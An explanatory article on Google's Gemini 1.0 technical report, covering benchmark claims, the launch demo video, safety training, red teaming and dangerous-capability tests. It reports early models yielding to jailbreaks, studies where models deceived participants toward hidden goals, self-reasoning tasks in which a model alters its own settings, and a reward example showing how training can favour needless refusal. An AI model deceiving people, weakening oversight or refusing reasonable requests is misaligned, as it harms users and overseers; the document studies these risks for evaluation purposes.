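# Google's Gemini 1.0 Technical Report and Its Safety Sections

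## The December 2023 launch, the report and the demonstration video

Gemini 1.0 is a family of AI models that Google announced on 6 December 2023. The models are multimodal, meaning they take in images, audio and video as well as text. They produce text and images. The same day, Google posted a 60-page PDF about them, *Gemini: A Family of Highly Capable Multimodal Models* (2023), under the collective byline "Gemini Team, Google".

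The December PDF is a technical report, a document resembling a scientific paper in which a developer describes a model's design, training, test results and safety work. The developer decides what goes into it. A model card is a much shorter, structured summary of a model's make-up, intended uses, limits and test results, for people deciding whether and how to use it. Google mentioned in the PDF that it writes a card for every approved Gemini model, as internal documentation and as a basis for what it tells outsiders, but it did not include one.

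Google later expanded the report, especially on safety, so a statement about "the Gemini report" may be true of only one version. Here, the *first version* is the PDF of 6 December 2023, and the *revised version* is the expanded 2024 text.

### The models and their release

Gemini 1.0 came in three sizes. Ultra was the largest and most capable, Pro was cheaper and faster to run, and Nano was small enough for a phone. Nano came in two versions, with 1.8 and 3.25 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). Google made both by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. It gave no parameter counts for Pro or Ultra. It listed the kinds of training data (web documents, books, code, images, audio and video) but not the amount.

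Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis, head of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, announced the public release plans in *Introducing Gemini* (2023). That day, Google's chatbot, then called Bard, began using a version of Pro in English in more than 170 countries and territories. Google also added Nano to the Pixel 8 Pro phone, where it summarised recordings and suggested replies to messages. Outside developers could build on Pro from 13 December.

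Google held Ultra back while it completed what Pichai and Hassabis called "extensive trust and safety checks", including red teaming by outside parties, in which testers attack a model as an adversary would. Selected customers, developers, partners and safety experts would try Ultra first. Everyone else would wait for Bard Advanced, which Hsiao (2023), in *Bard gets its biggest upgrade yet with Gemini*, promised for early 2024.

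Pre-training is the long main training run, in which a model learns general patterns from a very large body of data. Post-training then uses fine-tuning on examples and on human feedback to make the model useful and safe. A checkpoint is a saved state of a model during training, which the developer can test or release. According to Pichai and Hassabis, Google was still post-training Ultra in December, so the checkpoint behind the published scores was probably not the one that customers eventually used. The name "Gemini Ultra" also came to cover more than one model. In the revised version of *Gemini*, Google explains that it post-trained the family in two ways, producing Gemini Apps models for its chatbot and Gemini API models for developers.

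On 8 February 2024, two months after the launch, Google renamed Bard "Gemini" and opened Gemini Advanced, a paid product that used Ultra, at $19.99 a month in more than 150 countries and territories. Google announced this in *Bard becomes Gemini* (Hsiao, 2024), and the Associated Press covered the change the same day in *Google banishes Bard chatbot for AI rebrand as Gemini* (Liedtke, 2024).

### How many reports there are

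In a footnote to the first version of *Gemini*, Google promised to update the report "with more details ahead of the general availability of the Gemini Ultra model". The history of the document after that runs as follows:

- **6 December 2023:** Google posts the first version on its own site.
- **19 December 2023:** Google submits the report to arXiv, the public server for research preprints.
- **8 February 2024:** Gemini Advanced launches, and Hsiao's announcement points readers to "our updated Gemini Technical Report".
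- **2 April 2024:** The second arXiv version appears. This is the revised version.
- **20 May and 17 June 2024:** Google uploads a third and a fourth version to arXiv.

Hsiao's line is the best evidence for when a revised PDF first went up. If it is right, Google kept the promise in the footnote on the day of the launch rather than before it. It is unclear whether the February PDF already contained everything in the April text.

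The May and June versions probably changed little from the April one. The arXiv record of *Gemini* lists all three at 26,595 KB, compared with 26,031 KB for the December version. Rewriting the safety section would very likely have changed the file size, though editing a sentence in it might not have.

Google has replaced the first version of *Gemini* at its original address with the revised text, which has a 2025 copyright line and omits the footnote with the promise. Links in news stories from launch week therefore open a different document from the one the journalists had. Anyone checking old claims can find the first version in web archives.

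### The 90% score

Google led the launch with Ultra's score on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects such as law, biology and history. The exam's creators put human expert performance at 89.8%. Google reported 90.04% for Ultra and called it the first model to beat the experts. Gizmodo's *Gemini is better than anything OpenAI has on deck* quoted Eli Collins, a vice president at Google DeepMind, making the same claim.

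So the margin over the experts is about a quarter of a percentage point. It also depends on a method of answering that Google introduced in the report itself, called uncertainty-routed chain of thought. "Chain of thought" means that the model writes out its reasoning before it picks an answer. The method works like this:

1. The model answers the same question 32 times, with written reasoning each time. The answers can differ, because the model picks its words partly at random.
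2. If enough of the 32 answers agree, and the agreement passes a preset threshold, the majority answer counts.
3. If they don't agree enough, the method throws all 32 away and uses the "greedy" answer instead: the single answer that the model rates as most likely, with no written reasoning.

Google set the threshold separately for each model, using a validation set of questions kept apart from the test. The idea is that when a model's reasoning keeps leading to different answers, it is probably reducing accuracy, and the model's first guess is more likely to be right.

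To its credit, Google ran the method on OpenAI's GPT-4 as well, and published the results in the first version of *Gemini*:

| How the model answered | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 reasoned answers, with routing | 90.0% | 87.3% |
| 32 reasoned answers, no routing | 85.0% | about 87.3% |
| One greedy answer | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 83.7% | 86.4% |

Ultra leads only in the row that uses routing, Google's new method, where it is ahead by 2.7 points. The two models are level with greedy answers, and Ultra trails by 2.7 points with five solved examples in the prompt, which was the usual way to report MMLU. That last comparison is a bit less clean because the 86.4% is OpenAI's own reported figure, which Google did not rerun.

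If "no routing" means a plain majority vote, the scores roughly explain why routing helped Ultra so much. Routing uses the majority answer on questions where Ultra's 32 answers agreed and the greedy answer on the rest. It differs from plain voting only on the questions without agreement, where Ultra's first guess beat its reasoning by enough to raise the overall score from 85.0% to 90.0%. It differs from greedy answering only on the questions with agreement, where reasoning raised the overall score from 84.0% to 90.0%. GPT-4 gained its three points from reasoning without needing to fall back on greedy answers.

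The 90% score is a real result, but it measures the model combined with a procedure that takes 32 reasoned answers per question and sometimes an additional greedy one. It is therefore weak evidence that Ultra knew more than GPT-4.

Google's publicity presented the comparison more simply. In the text of their launch post, Pichai and Hassabis credit a "new benchmark approach" that lets Gemini think more carefully about hard questions, but they give no GPT-4 score obtained the same way. Google's Gemini product page, in a copy from after February 2024, sets Ultra's 90.0% beside GPT-4's 86.4%, with a small note that the prompting techniques differ. At least one version of the page also gave GPT-4's score under the same approach, 87.29%, in a footnote. Google therefore disclosed the comparison, but someone who read only the headline figures would have seen a 3.6-point lead for Ultra and not learned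 that GPT-4 scored higher under the usual test.

Critics quickly objected, though not always accurately. *Google's Multimodal Challenger*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, called the achievement misleading and pointed to the five-example scores, but it wrongly described Ultra's method as prompting with 32 "examples" when the model had sampled 32 answers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote on thezvi that GPT-4 could reach about 89% with creative prompting of its own. If so, a good part of Ultra's remaining lead reflects how much effort went into the prompts.

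Gizmodo's *Google Definitely Had Its 'Hands-On' That Gemini AI Demo* repeated Bloomberg's complaint that Google had compared an unreleased model with a version of GPT-4 from March 2023, even though OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo the month before the launch. Gizmodo added that Pro, the model people could use, scored more than seven points below GPT-4 on MMLU. That comparison favors Pro because it uses the 79.1% Pro scored with eight chain-of-thought samples per question. With five examples in the prompt, Pro scored 71.8%, almost 15 points behind GPT-4.

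Another headline claim was that Ultra beat the previous best result on 30 of 32 benchmarks, but the first version of *Gemini* shows that Ultra's own record was at most 25 out of 27. The 30 include all five tests of speech recognition and speech translation, yet Google notes in the audio section that it had not yet evaluated Ultra on audio, and the scores there belong to Pro and Nano. Among the image results, Ultra scored 77.8% on VQAv2, a test of questions about photographs, while an older Google model scored 86.1%. Google did not count this as a loss, on the grounds that the older model had special training for that test and Ultra had none.

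Google was more open about contamination, which occurs when test questions or close variants of them leak into training data. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Ultra scored 87.8% against GPT-4's 95.3%. Google then trained Ultra for a hundred extra steps on web extracts related to the test, and its score rose to 96.0%. Mowshowitz read this as a strong hint that GPT-4's score came from leaked data. The experiment shows that a small amount of relevant data can easily raise a model's HellaSwag score, but it can't show what was in OpenAI's training set.

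### The "Hands-on with Gemini" video

Far more people probably saw the launch video than read any table in the report. In "Hands-on with Gemini" a person draws, gestures and talks, and the model appears to follow along live. In the best-known part, which Robison (2023) describes in *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*, the model identifies a squiggly line, then the added curves, then the finished duck, and gives facts about ducks along the way. Android Authority (2023), in *Google's Gemini AI is impressive, but that viral demo isn't completely real*, wrote that the replies came so fast that they could have been a person's.

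Google's disclaimer in the video's YouTube description stated that "latency has been reduced and Gemini outputs have been shortened for brevity". Viewers could learn from this that the real model was slower and wordier, but not that it had received no voice or video input.

Within two days of the launch, the columnist Parmy Olson reported in Bloomberg that the demonstration had not run in real time or by voice. A Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had made it by "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text".

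Google had already explained the method in a post on its developer blog, which is meant for programmers, while the general audience got the one-line disclaimer. On 7 December Oriol Vinyals, a co-lead of Gemini, referred to the post as having appeared "yesterday", which was launch day. According to Gizmodo, the prompts in the post differed from the lines in the video and were longer and more careful.

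Vinyals defended the first video by saying that the team had given Gemini sequences of images and text and had it respond. He attached a second clip. According to Android Authority, it shows the model receiving an opening instruction to pay attention to the order of objects in a picture, then a still image with a typed prompt, and returning a written message after four or five seconds. The second clip is an honest demonstration of a capable model, though much less striking than the first video.

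Sissie Hsiao, the executive in charge of Bard, went further on 11 December at a Fortune conference. "The video is completely real," she said, as Robison reported. "All the prompts and the model responses are real." She acknowledged that Google had shortened parts. The responses may well have been real, since nobody showed that Google had invented one. But her claim about the prompts is true only if she meant the typed ones in the blog post. Viewers took the words spoken in the video for the prompts, and according to Gizmodo's account of the blog post, they were not.

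The report contains mixed evidence on how far the video was from what the models could do. Gemini takes in video as still frames, so using them in the demonstration was not misleading in itself. For its video benchmarks, Google gave the model 16 equally spaced frames from each clip, which would be about one every eight seconds in a two-minute clip. For the demonstration, however, people chose the moments that mattered and wrote text to go with them, and finding the right moment is a large part of following a live scene.

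The video's spoken questions also had some basis in the report. The first version of *Gemini* includes an example in which a user making an omelet sends photographs and asks about them aloud. The model tells the user to whisk the eggs, later judges from a new picture that the omelet is almost ready and, when asked why it is not ready yet, explains that the eggs are still runny. Google calls the answers "reasonably accurate". But the user sends one picture and asks one question at a time, and the example does not show the model watching continuously or how quickly it responds.

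Google did not name the model behind the omelet example. Gizmodo thought the video probably used Ultra. The report had no audio scores for Ultra, only a remark that Google expected better performance from a larger model.

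## What the safety section said, and how the 2024 revision changed it

The first version of *Gemini* spends four of its 60 pages on safety, under the title "Responsible Deployment". Most of those pages describe how Google makes a model safe, with very little on what it found when it did this for Gemini. The revised version reports many more findings but gives numbers for few of them.

### The process in the first version

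Google began with impact assessments, which are written analyses of a model's possible benefits and harms to society. It drew on academic research, similar exercises at other companies, expert advice and informal attempts to break the model. The assessments covered factuality, child safety, harmful content, cybersecurity, biological risks and representation. Google used them to choose protections and inform deployment decisions. It did not publish them, so outsiders can't tell which harms it considered likely or serious.

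The model policy came next. It is a set of rules on child safety, hate speech, factual accuracy, fairness and inclusion, and harassment. Google treats the policy as "an indication of launch-readiness", which suggests a pass mark, but the first version of the report doesn't give one.

Google then tested the models against the policy in several ways. The team building Gemini ran *development evaluations* during training to see whether the model was improving. A group outside that team ran *assurance evaluations* at major milestones to inform governance and review. This group kept its test data from the developers and shared only general lessons with them. Partners outside Google ran *external evaluations*, and specialist employees did red teaming.

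*Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024), Google's own account of this work, explains why assurance tests need separate prompts. One reason is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. Developers who tune a model against a known set of prompts may fix its answers to those prompts but leave similar problems untouched.

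Separating development testing from assurance testing is sensible, but the two were less separate than they sound. In the revised version of *Gemini*, Google explains that it generated one collection of hostile text prompts and split it between them. This stops Google from tuning a model to the exact test questions, but does much less to catch problems that the whole collection misses.

For the external tests, the first version cites the White House commitments, voluntary promises that leading AI companies made to the Biden administration in July 2023. These included outside red teaming for misuse, societal risks and national security concerns such as biological and cyber threats. Google used the commitments mainly as a list of topics for its testers. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, told Fortune (2025) that the commitments also included a promise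 to produce safety reports. The first version says Google planned to share more results, but it doesn't present this as part of the commitments.

### How the safety training worked

Google's protections started with the training data, from which it filtered high-risk content. The first version of *Gemini* goes into more detail on post-training, which ran roughly as follows:

1. Google listed about 20 types of harm, such as hate speech, medical advice and encouragement of dangerous behavior.
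2. Policy experts and engineers wrote queries likely to provoke each type, and language models generated more from keywords.
3. Google ran Gemini on the queries and compared answers side by side to find weak areas.
4. For those areas, a language model revised draft answers to fit passages of Google's content policy, which Google calls "constitutions", and chose between candidates.
5. Google fine-tuned Gemini on the resulting examples.

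Step 4 is loosely based on Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. The method is attractive because a model can revise far more answers than people can write.

Google also used reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people say which answers they prefer, a separate "reward model" learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the main model towards answers that score well. Google's reward model scored helpfulness, factuality and safety separately, and Google combined the scores in a weighted sum:

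reward = (helpfulness weight × helpfulness) + (factuality weight × factuality) + (safety weight × safety)

Google has not published the weights. To see why they matter, suppose a user asks how much of a common painkiller is safe to take. The numbers below are made up, and the weights are in the order helpfulness, factuality, safety.

| Possible answer | Helpfulness | Factuality | Safety | Reward with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | Reward with weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 |
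|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to discuss it | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.64 | **0.91** |
| Gives the dose on the label and a warning | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | **0.86** | 0.89 |
| Confidently gives too high a dose | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.19 |

The careful answer scores highest by a wide margin with the first set of weights, but the refusal scores slightly higher with the second, so training would teach the model to refuse a reasonable question. The dangerous answer loses with both sets, so a developer that looked only at harmful outputs might not notice the difference. Google wrote that the reward model's training data has to balance cases where the model should decline against cases where it should help.

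Google reported that in Gemini Pro the recipe dealt with "a majority" of the text harms it had identified, with no perceptible loss of helpfulness. A majority could be anything from 51% to 99%, and the claim covers only text harms that Google had already found.

### The factuality results

The safety section of the first version has one table of results, which compares the finished Gemini Pro with a version that had no training aimed at factuality.

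| Test | Without factuality training | Finished Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Answers containing factual errors | 7.9% | 3.4% |
| Attribution to a source in the prompt | 40.2% | 59.7% |
| Correct hedging on unanswerable questions | 0% | 69.3% |

To measure the error rate, people fact-checked answers to questions that mostly came without a source. People also checked attribution, which means staying faithful to a supplied text, for example when summarizing a document. Hedging means admitting that a question can't be answered, either because it rests on a false premise or because the supplied document doesn't contain the information. Google scored hedging automatically.

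The gains are large, and for the two human-checked tests the 95% confidence intervals don't come close to overlapping. The finished model still failed to hedge correctly on about three in ten unanswerable questions, and its attribution score was below 60%.

The hedging score started at 0%. A model that never hedges would get full marks on any answerable question, so the test probably contained only unanswerable ones. If so, it didn't measure whether the trained model had started to hedge on questions it could have answered.

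The table has no results for Ultra, the model Google was promoting, or for competitors. It also doesn't cover hate speech, child safety or dangerous instructions. The first version's safety section shows how often Pro got facts wrong, but not how often any Gemini model produced the kinds of content that the safety training was meant to prevent.

Google moved this table out of the safety section in the revised version of *Gemini* and changed some of the figures. The error rate now falls from 6.7% to 3.8%, and attribution rises from 40.2% to 60.0%, while hedging is unchanged. The new table is for "Gemini API Pro", so Google probably tested a different checkpoint. The text still describes the error rate as "halved", although the drop is now 43% rather than 57%.

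### Deployment and internal review

The first version covers deployment in one sentence about internal model cards. The section ends with the Responsibility and Safety Council, a group inside Google DeepMind that reviews projects against Google's AI Principles. The council commented on the assessments, policies, tests and protections for Gemini, and set "specific evaluation targets" in areas such as child safety. Google did not disclose the targets or whether the models met them.

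According to Weidinger and colleagues, the council's members met before the first Gemini release to learn how to interpret the assurance results they were about to receive. Earlier reviews of multimodal models had also shown that Google needed better ways to measure bias across combinations of text and images, which led to new tests. The council therefore influenced the research, but the paper gives no example of it delaying or changing a release. Its members are senior Google DeepMind staff, so it is not an independent check.

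### New detail on training in the revised version

In the revised version of *Gemini*, Google explains more about what went wrong during safety training. The most useful finding is that safety examples made only of text were "ineffective" against harmful queries that combined text with images, so Google had to build separate multimodal training sets. At least with Google's methods, safety rules learned from text didn't carry over to images, even though the model had learned from text, images, audio and video together from the start.

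Google also found it hard to fix new problems quickly in a way that covered related ones. It responded by having models reason from the concepts in the safety policy rather than learn from one harmful example at a time. It used local experts for other languages and regions, since hate speech targets different groups in Japan than in the United States.

To show the effect of its protections, Google printed two answers to a request for a credible-looking web page claiming that the Earth is flat. An earlier version of Bard, running on Google's previous model PaLM 2, wrote the page and invited visitors to join a "community of truth seekers". The chatbot running Gemini Pro declined, explained that science has disproved the idea, recommended reliable sources, and suggested clear disclaimers in case the page was satire.

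Google labels the Gemini answer "safer and more helpful". "Safer" is fair, but "more helpful" is an exaggeration, because the user asked for a web page and didn't get one. The comparison is also between two different models, so it can't show how much of the difference came from safety training.

### Content safety and bias

Google tested the models' answers without the safety filters that users would normally have, to find out how the models behaved on their own. It built the prompts differently for each kind of input:

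| Input | Source of the hostile prompts | Google's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A language model generated prompts in 12 languages from examples that people had collected and checked | Violations fell over time; medical advice and harassment remained weak areas |
| Images | Experienced content moderators found images and wrote questions about them | Early models could produce captions that broke the policy; later ones did notably better |
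| Video | Google worked with an internal group of more than 1,000 employees, representing 39 countries and regions | Hate and dangerous content were weak areas, partly because models invented details |

Google is candid about the weak areas, but it describes every violation rate in words, without figures. For text, it reports "sequential improvement over time in total content policy violation rates", so it must have had the rates. That description would fit a fall from 40% to 30% or from 2% to 0.1%.

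It is reasonable to be careful with such figures, because the rate depends heavily on how hostile the prompts are, and a company that tests with more hostile prompts would look worse. Google could have published the rates with a description of the prompts, or at least the size of the improvement. Without either, nobody outside Google can judge whether the remaining problem was small.

The results on bias do include some numbers. One test, the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), uses questions built around stereotypes and is scored from -1, for answers that counter the stereotype, to 1, for answers that reinforce it. Gemini's average stayed close to zero, which is a good result, but the test is easy. Google noted that capable models quickly reach about 99% accuracy on most tests of this kind, and called for better ones. An average near zero can also occur when opposite biases cancel out.

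Google also had the model continue 10,000 harmless opening passages and used an automatic classifier to score the continuations for toxicity. The average score was around 6%, which doesn't mean that 6% of the continuations were toxic. Google took the measurement during pre-training, before the safety training, so it is weak evidence about the model that people used.

Google found no large differences in the quality of image captions for people of different skin tones and gender appearances. But the models worked less well on pictures from poorer regions and from outside North America and Europe. They would also make guesses that a photograph can't support, such as a person's level of education, when asked. Google saw no consistent pattern of this happening more with one group than another.

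### Google's own red teaming

Google's security red team imitated several types of attacker, setting each one's goals and skills and then trying to achieve those goals. These ranged from a persistent amateur with a few hours to spare to an expert able to fine-tune models. Early versions of Gemini were vulnerable to simple "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and complied with requests that promoted violence, self-harm and dangerous substances. Google reports that it addressed this in later models, but gives no results from a repeat test.

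A second exercise examined whether failures affected some demographic groups more than others, and compared mild attacks with strong ones. The revised version again gives no rates, but the testers found weaknesses across the policy areas even under mild attack, and a higher share of strong attacks succeeded. This is probably the most worrying safety finding in the revision, because the red teaming used an Ultra checkpoint from December 2023, not an early prototype.

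To test Gemini Advanced, Google recruited 164 of its employees in 24 countries, who submitted more than 1,400 queries or conversations. That is eight or nine each, which is not many for a product about to launch in much of the world. Google also had other data, including more than 100,000 safety ratings and an internal trial with about 100,000 queries in its first 14 hours. These figures show how much testing Google did, but not how often the product failed.

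### The external testing

Starting in 2023, Google gave a small set of outside groups access to Ultra for several weeks. The groups examined risks that included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cybersecurity, models' ability to copy themselves, and societal harms such as bias. Google advised on scope, but each group designed its own tests and wrote its own report. The groups therefore had real independence in method, more than the first version of the technical report had described.

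The groups had more limited, "black-box" access, so they could send the model prompts and read its answers but could not inspect its internal workings. They worked with a December 2023 checkpoint of the developer model, with safety training already applied and safety filters on by default. Groups using the programming interface could turn some filters down or off, but Google wanted most testing done with the filters on, so that the tests would reflect what an end user would experience and cover more than the safety of the model alone.

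Testing with filters on makes sense for finding out whether an ordinary user will run into harmful content, but less so for finding out what the model is capable of, because a filter can hide a dangerous ability without removing it. Google ran its own content-safety tests without filters, so the outside testers mostly examined a better-protected system than Google's staff did.

In *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, Stein-Perlman (2024) argues that testers should have more access than users, ideally including a version of the model without safety training and permission to fine-tune it. If skilled testers with those advantages can't get dangerous help from a model, users are much less likely to. The argument is stronger for stolen models, since a thief could remove the protections. Stein-Perlman also distinguishes red teaming, where an expert might spend about ten hours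 probing a model, from evaluations by specialist teams with thousands of hours of preparation.

This criticism is mostly right about Ultra, but Stein-Perlman slightly overstates the point about filters. Some testers could switch some of them off, though none could remove the safety training. Mary Phuong, a Google DeepMind researcher, pointed out that the post had left out the external testing of the next model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Stein-Perlman corrected it. Google also published high-level results from the testers for that model.

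Google published no results from the external testing of Ultra and didn't name the groups that did it. According to Stein-Perlman, they apparently included the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body. Fortune later reported that Google had given the institute earlier generations of Gemini to evaluate. Weidinger and colleagues write that outside testing used Google's computing power and engineering time and produced insights that would have been hard to get otherwise, but they don't say what those insights were. The external testing therefore gives readers very little evidence about Ultra's safety, however useful it was to Google.

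Google has since become more open about who tests its models. Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside organizations that tested Gemini 3. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a trial with partners including the Singapore AI Safety Institute. The trial uses cryptography to hide the partners' test questions from Google, so that the company can't train on them. The model being tested is a Flash Lite model, one of the smaller, cheaper Gemini models.

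## The dangerous-capability tests and what they concluded

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model can do things that could enable large-scale harm, such as offensive hacking. A model might follow every content rule in ordinary use and still have such an ability, so developers test for it separately. In the first version of the *Gemini* report, Google said only that its assurance evaluations included "ongoing" testing for potential biohazards, persuasion and cybersecurity, and gave no results.

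In the revised version, Google added a table of findings in five areas. The last is information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats.

| Area | What Google tested | What Google concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Solving hacking puzzles; spotting security flaws and security fixes in code | Ultra solved various entry-level puzzles, but all models struggled with longer exploration and planning; accuracy at spotting flaws and fixes was "notably low" |
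| Persuasion and deception | One-to-one conversations with human participants | Some successes at deceiving or influencing people, but "mixed" results overall |
| Self-proliferation | Acquiring resources and self-improvement | Not close to succeeding on most tasks |
| Situational awareness | Noticing and changing the software around the model when that would help it | "Generally incapable" of noticing such opportunities without hints |
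| CBRN information | Answers to hostile questions, and knowledge tests | "Unlikely" to provide information that would lead to catastrophic harm |

The table has no scores. Those appeared in a separate paper by Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (March 2024). They tested Gemini 1.0 models in the first four areas, and called the fourth "self-reasoning" instead of situational awareness. They left out CBRN because its tests were still under development, so the CBRN findings in Google's table probably come from early versions of those tests.

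Phuong and colleagues found no evidence of strong dangerous capabilities, but they flagged "early warning signs". The stronger models had rudimentary abilities in all four areas, which suggests that models may develop dangerous abilities as they improve in general, even if nobody trains them to.

### Offensive cybersecurity

The hacking puzzles were "capture-the-flag" challenges, a common exercise in security training. The organizer hides a piece of text in a deliberately insecure system, and the player has to break in and find it. Google gave the models a command line, so they could type instructions to a computer, read the output and try again.

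Phuong and colleagues used about 80 challenges from a public collection called InterCode-CTF, 13 that Google DeepMind wrote, and 13 from Hack The Box, a training platform for security professionals. The models solved some of the easier challenges but none from Hack The Box. Easy challenges may take only a few commands, but hard ones require the player to explore a system, keep track of what they have found and give up on dead ends, so the results support Google's conclusion that the models struggled with planning.

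The low accuracy at spotting flaws is weaker evidence. Google tested whether models could find vulnerabilities in the source code of individual functions, which are small units of a program. Whether a function is vulnerable often depends on how the rest of the program uses it. A human expert who saw only the function might also do badly, so a low score could reflect a poor test as much as a weak model.

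### Persuasion and deception

Phuong and colleagues ran several kinds of conversation study, with around 100 participants for each model. In one, participants rated the model after it tried to build rapport with them. In another, the model had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to click a link. A third measured how much of a cash bonus participants gave to charity after the model encouraged them to donate, and a fourth tested whether the model could convince participants of a false answer to a factual question.

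In the last study, human persuaders were better than the models at misleading people. The researchers apparently had little trouble getting the models to lie, so safety training probably doesn't explain the gap.

Even so, Phuong and colleagues judged persuasion and deception to be the most mature of the four capabilities. "Mixed" is a fair summary of the studies, but Google's table doesn't show that the models were furthest along in this area.

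The studies are harder to interpret as evidence about real-world harm. Much of the difficulty in an influence campaign may lie in deciding whom to approach and what to get them to do, and the researchers made those decisions for the model. This matters a lot if the danger is a model acting on its own, but less if it is a human criminal using the model, since the criminal can make those decisions. The studies are also a poor guide to political persuasion, because people probably hold their political views more firmly than their answers to a quiz.

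### Self-proliferation

Self-proliferation means a model obtaining money or computing power and using it to run and spread copies of itself. Google tested *agents*, which are models connected to tools and left to work through a task in many steps. The tasks covered parts of self-proliferation, such as setting up software on a new machine.

Pass-or-fail scoring doesn't distinguish an agent that fails at the last step from one that fails at the first, so Phuong and colleagues divided the tasks into milestones. They also measured how much help an agent needed from a human expert, in bits of information. For example, an expert who picks the best of eight suggested next steps supplies at most three bits, because three yes-or-no choices can single out one option among eight. If later models need fewer bits for the same task, they are getting closer to doing it alone, even if their pass rate is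 still zero.

Google concluded that the agents were not close to succeeding on "most" tasks, which implies that they were close on at least a few. Google's table doesn't identify those tasks or show how much they would matter. Setting up software, for instance, is an ordinary skill that many legitimate users want a model to have, and the danger comes from an agent that can do all the steps in sequence without help.

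### Situational awareness

In these tests, the model had to change its own setup to complete a task. For example, the task might require it to handle more text than a setting allowed. The model had to work out that the setting was the obstacle, find it and change it. This matters for safety because a model that can change its own settings might also be able to weaken human oversight.

"Situational awareness" often has a broader meaning that includes a model knowing it is an AI or is being tested, so "self-reasoning" is the more accurate name for what Google measured.

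The models generally did not notice the opportunity "without hints", but this does not show how well they could exploit one that somebody had pointed out. A user could easily supply a hint, so the result is more reassuring about a model acting on its own than about one that a person is helping.

### CBRN information

Google describes its biological, radiological and nuclear tests in two different ways in the same table entry. It first says it asked 50 adversarial questions in each field and had experts rate the answers on points such as accuracy and usefulness to a non-expert. A few lines later, it says it used multiple-choice questions. It may have done both, or one description may be left over from an earlier draft.

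A multiple-choice test measures whether a model recognizes facts, while experts reading full answers can judge whether they would help someone cause harm. For chemical risks, Google used only a set of more than 360 closed-ended questions, with no human raters.

The conclusion that the models were "unlikely" to provide information leading to catastrophic harm comes without a probability or a threshold that the models had to stay below. It would also still be true if a model gave real help with a smaller attack. This conclusion has the weakest support of the five, because it has no scores behind it and Phuong and colleagues did not cover the area.

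### The order of events

In January 2024, Google apparently ran the four sets of tests described in Phuong and colleagues' paper. Pro was already in public use, so the results could not have affected its release, but they could have affected Ultra's release on 8 February. In December, Google had described some testing as ongoing, so it may also have had earlier results.

In the revised version, Google promises more detail on the table in "an upcoming paper". Phuong and colleagues had already published their paper when that version went onto arXiv on 2 April, so Google probably wrote the table before late March, perhaps for the February update.

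For the paper, Google DeepMind also hired eight professional forecasters to estimate when AI models would reach high scores on the tests. Their median dates ranged from 2025 to 2029, depending on the capability. Google didn't commit to doing anything when a model reached those scores.

### Results without thresholds

In early 2024, Google had published no rule for which test results would stop a release, and a test can control a release only if someone has set such a rule in advance. In the revised report, Google describes the dangerous-capability tests as an early-warning system for "highlighting upcoming areas for safety investment". It also writes that assurance evaluations, which include these tests, inform deployment decisions, but it doesn't explain what result would change a decision.

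Google also ran the dangerous-capability tests less often than the others. It ran the content-safety tests on every post-trained checkpoint that it released in a product, but the dangerous-capability tests only on certain checkpoints with greater or new abilities. It might therefore have released a model without ever running these tests on it.

In Google's defense, Phuong and colleagues presented their work as a pilot to prepare for future models. It is hard to set a sensible threshold for a test nobody has tried before, and a threshold on the code-flaw test might have measured nothing useful. The models also solved none of the 13 professional-level hacking challenges, so they would probably have passed under any reasonable rule.

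Pro's weakness in these four areas is a good defense of releasing Gemini 1.0, but a weaker defense of the process. Google found this weakness after millions of people could already use Pro, and no published rule would have stopped the company from launching Ultra in February if the January results had been alarming.

### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind published its first set of thresholds on 17 May 2024, about three months after Ultra's release. It was the third frontier AI company to adopt a safety framework, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* calls the thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Each describes an ability at which a model may pose a severe risk unless the developer adds protections.

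*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) summarizes one of the cybersecurity levels as concerning models that could fully automate opportunistic cyberattacks. That is much more specific than "struggled with longer exploration and planning", because it identifies the ability that would require a response. Google DeepMind did not apply the framework immediately, but planned to have it working by early 2025.

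A critical level describes what a model can do in the world, so Google uses *alert thresholds* to connect that level to test scores. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on a later generation of models, explains that Google sets each threshold low enough that a model scoring below it is unlikely to reach the critical level before the next regular round of testing.

As a made-up example, suppose a score of 80 on some test corresponds to a critical level, and models usually gain 10 points between rounds of testing. An alert threshold of 65 would leave some room for error. But if progress sped up to 20 points a round, a model could score 64 without triggering the alert and be past the critical level by the next round. The method therefore depends on Google predicting the pace of progress correctly. Google also runs extra tests when it expects or sees unusually fast progress, which reduces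 this risk but doesn't remove it.

The first version of the framework did not cover all the areas in the 2024 table. Google DeepMind has since revised it three times, in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026, according to its *Frontier safety* page. The table below compares the first version with the newest, version 3.1, using Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* as the source for the latter.

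| Area in the 2024 table | Version 1.0 (May 2024) | Version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | Cyber |
| Persuasion and deception | None | Harmful manipulation |
| Self-proliferation | Autonomy | No separate level |
| Situational awareness | None | A "tracked" level, together with stealth |
| CBRN information | Biosecurity only | CBRN |

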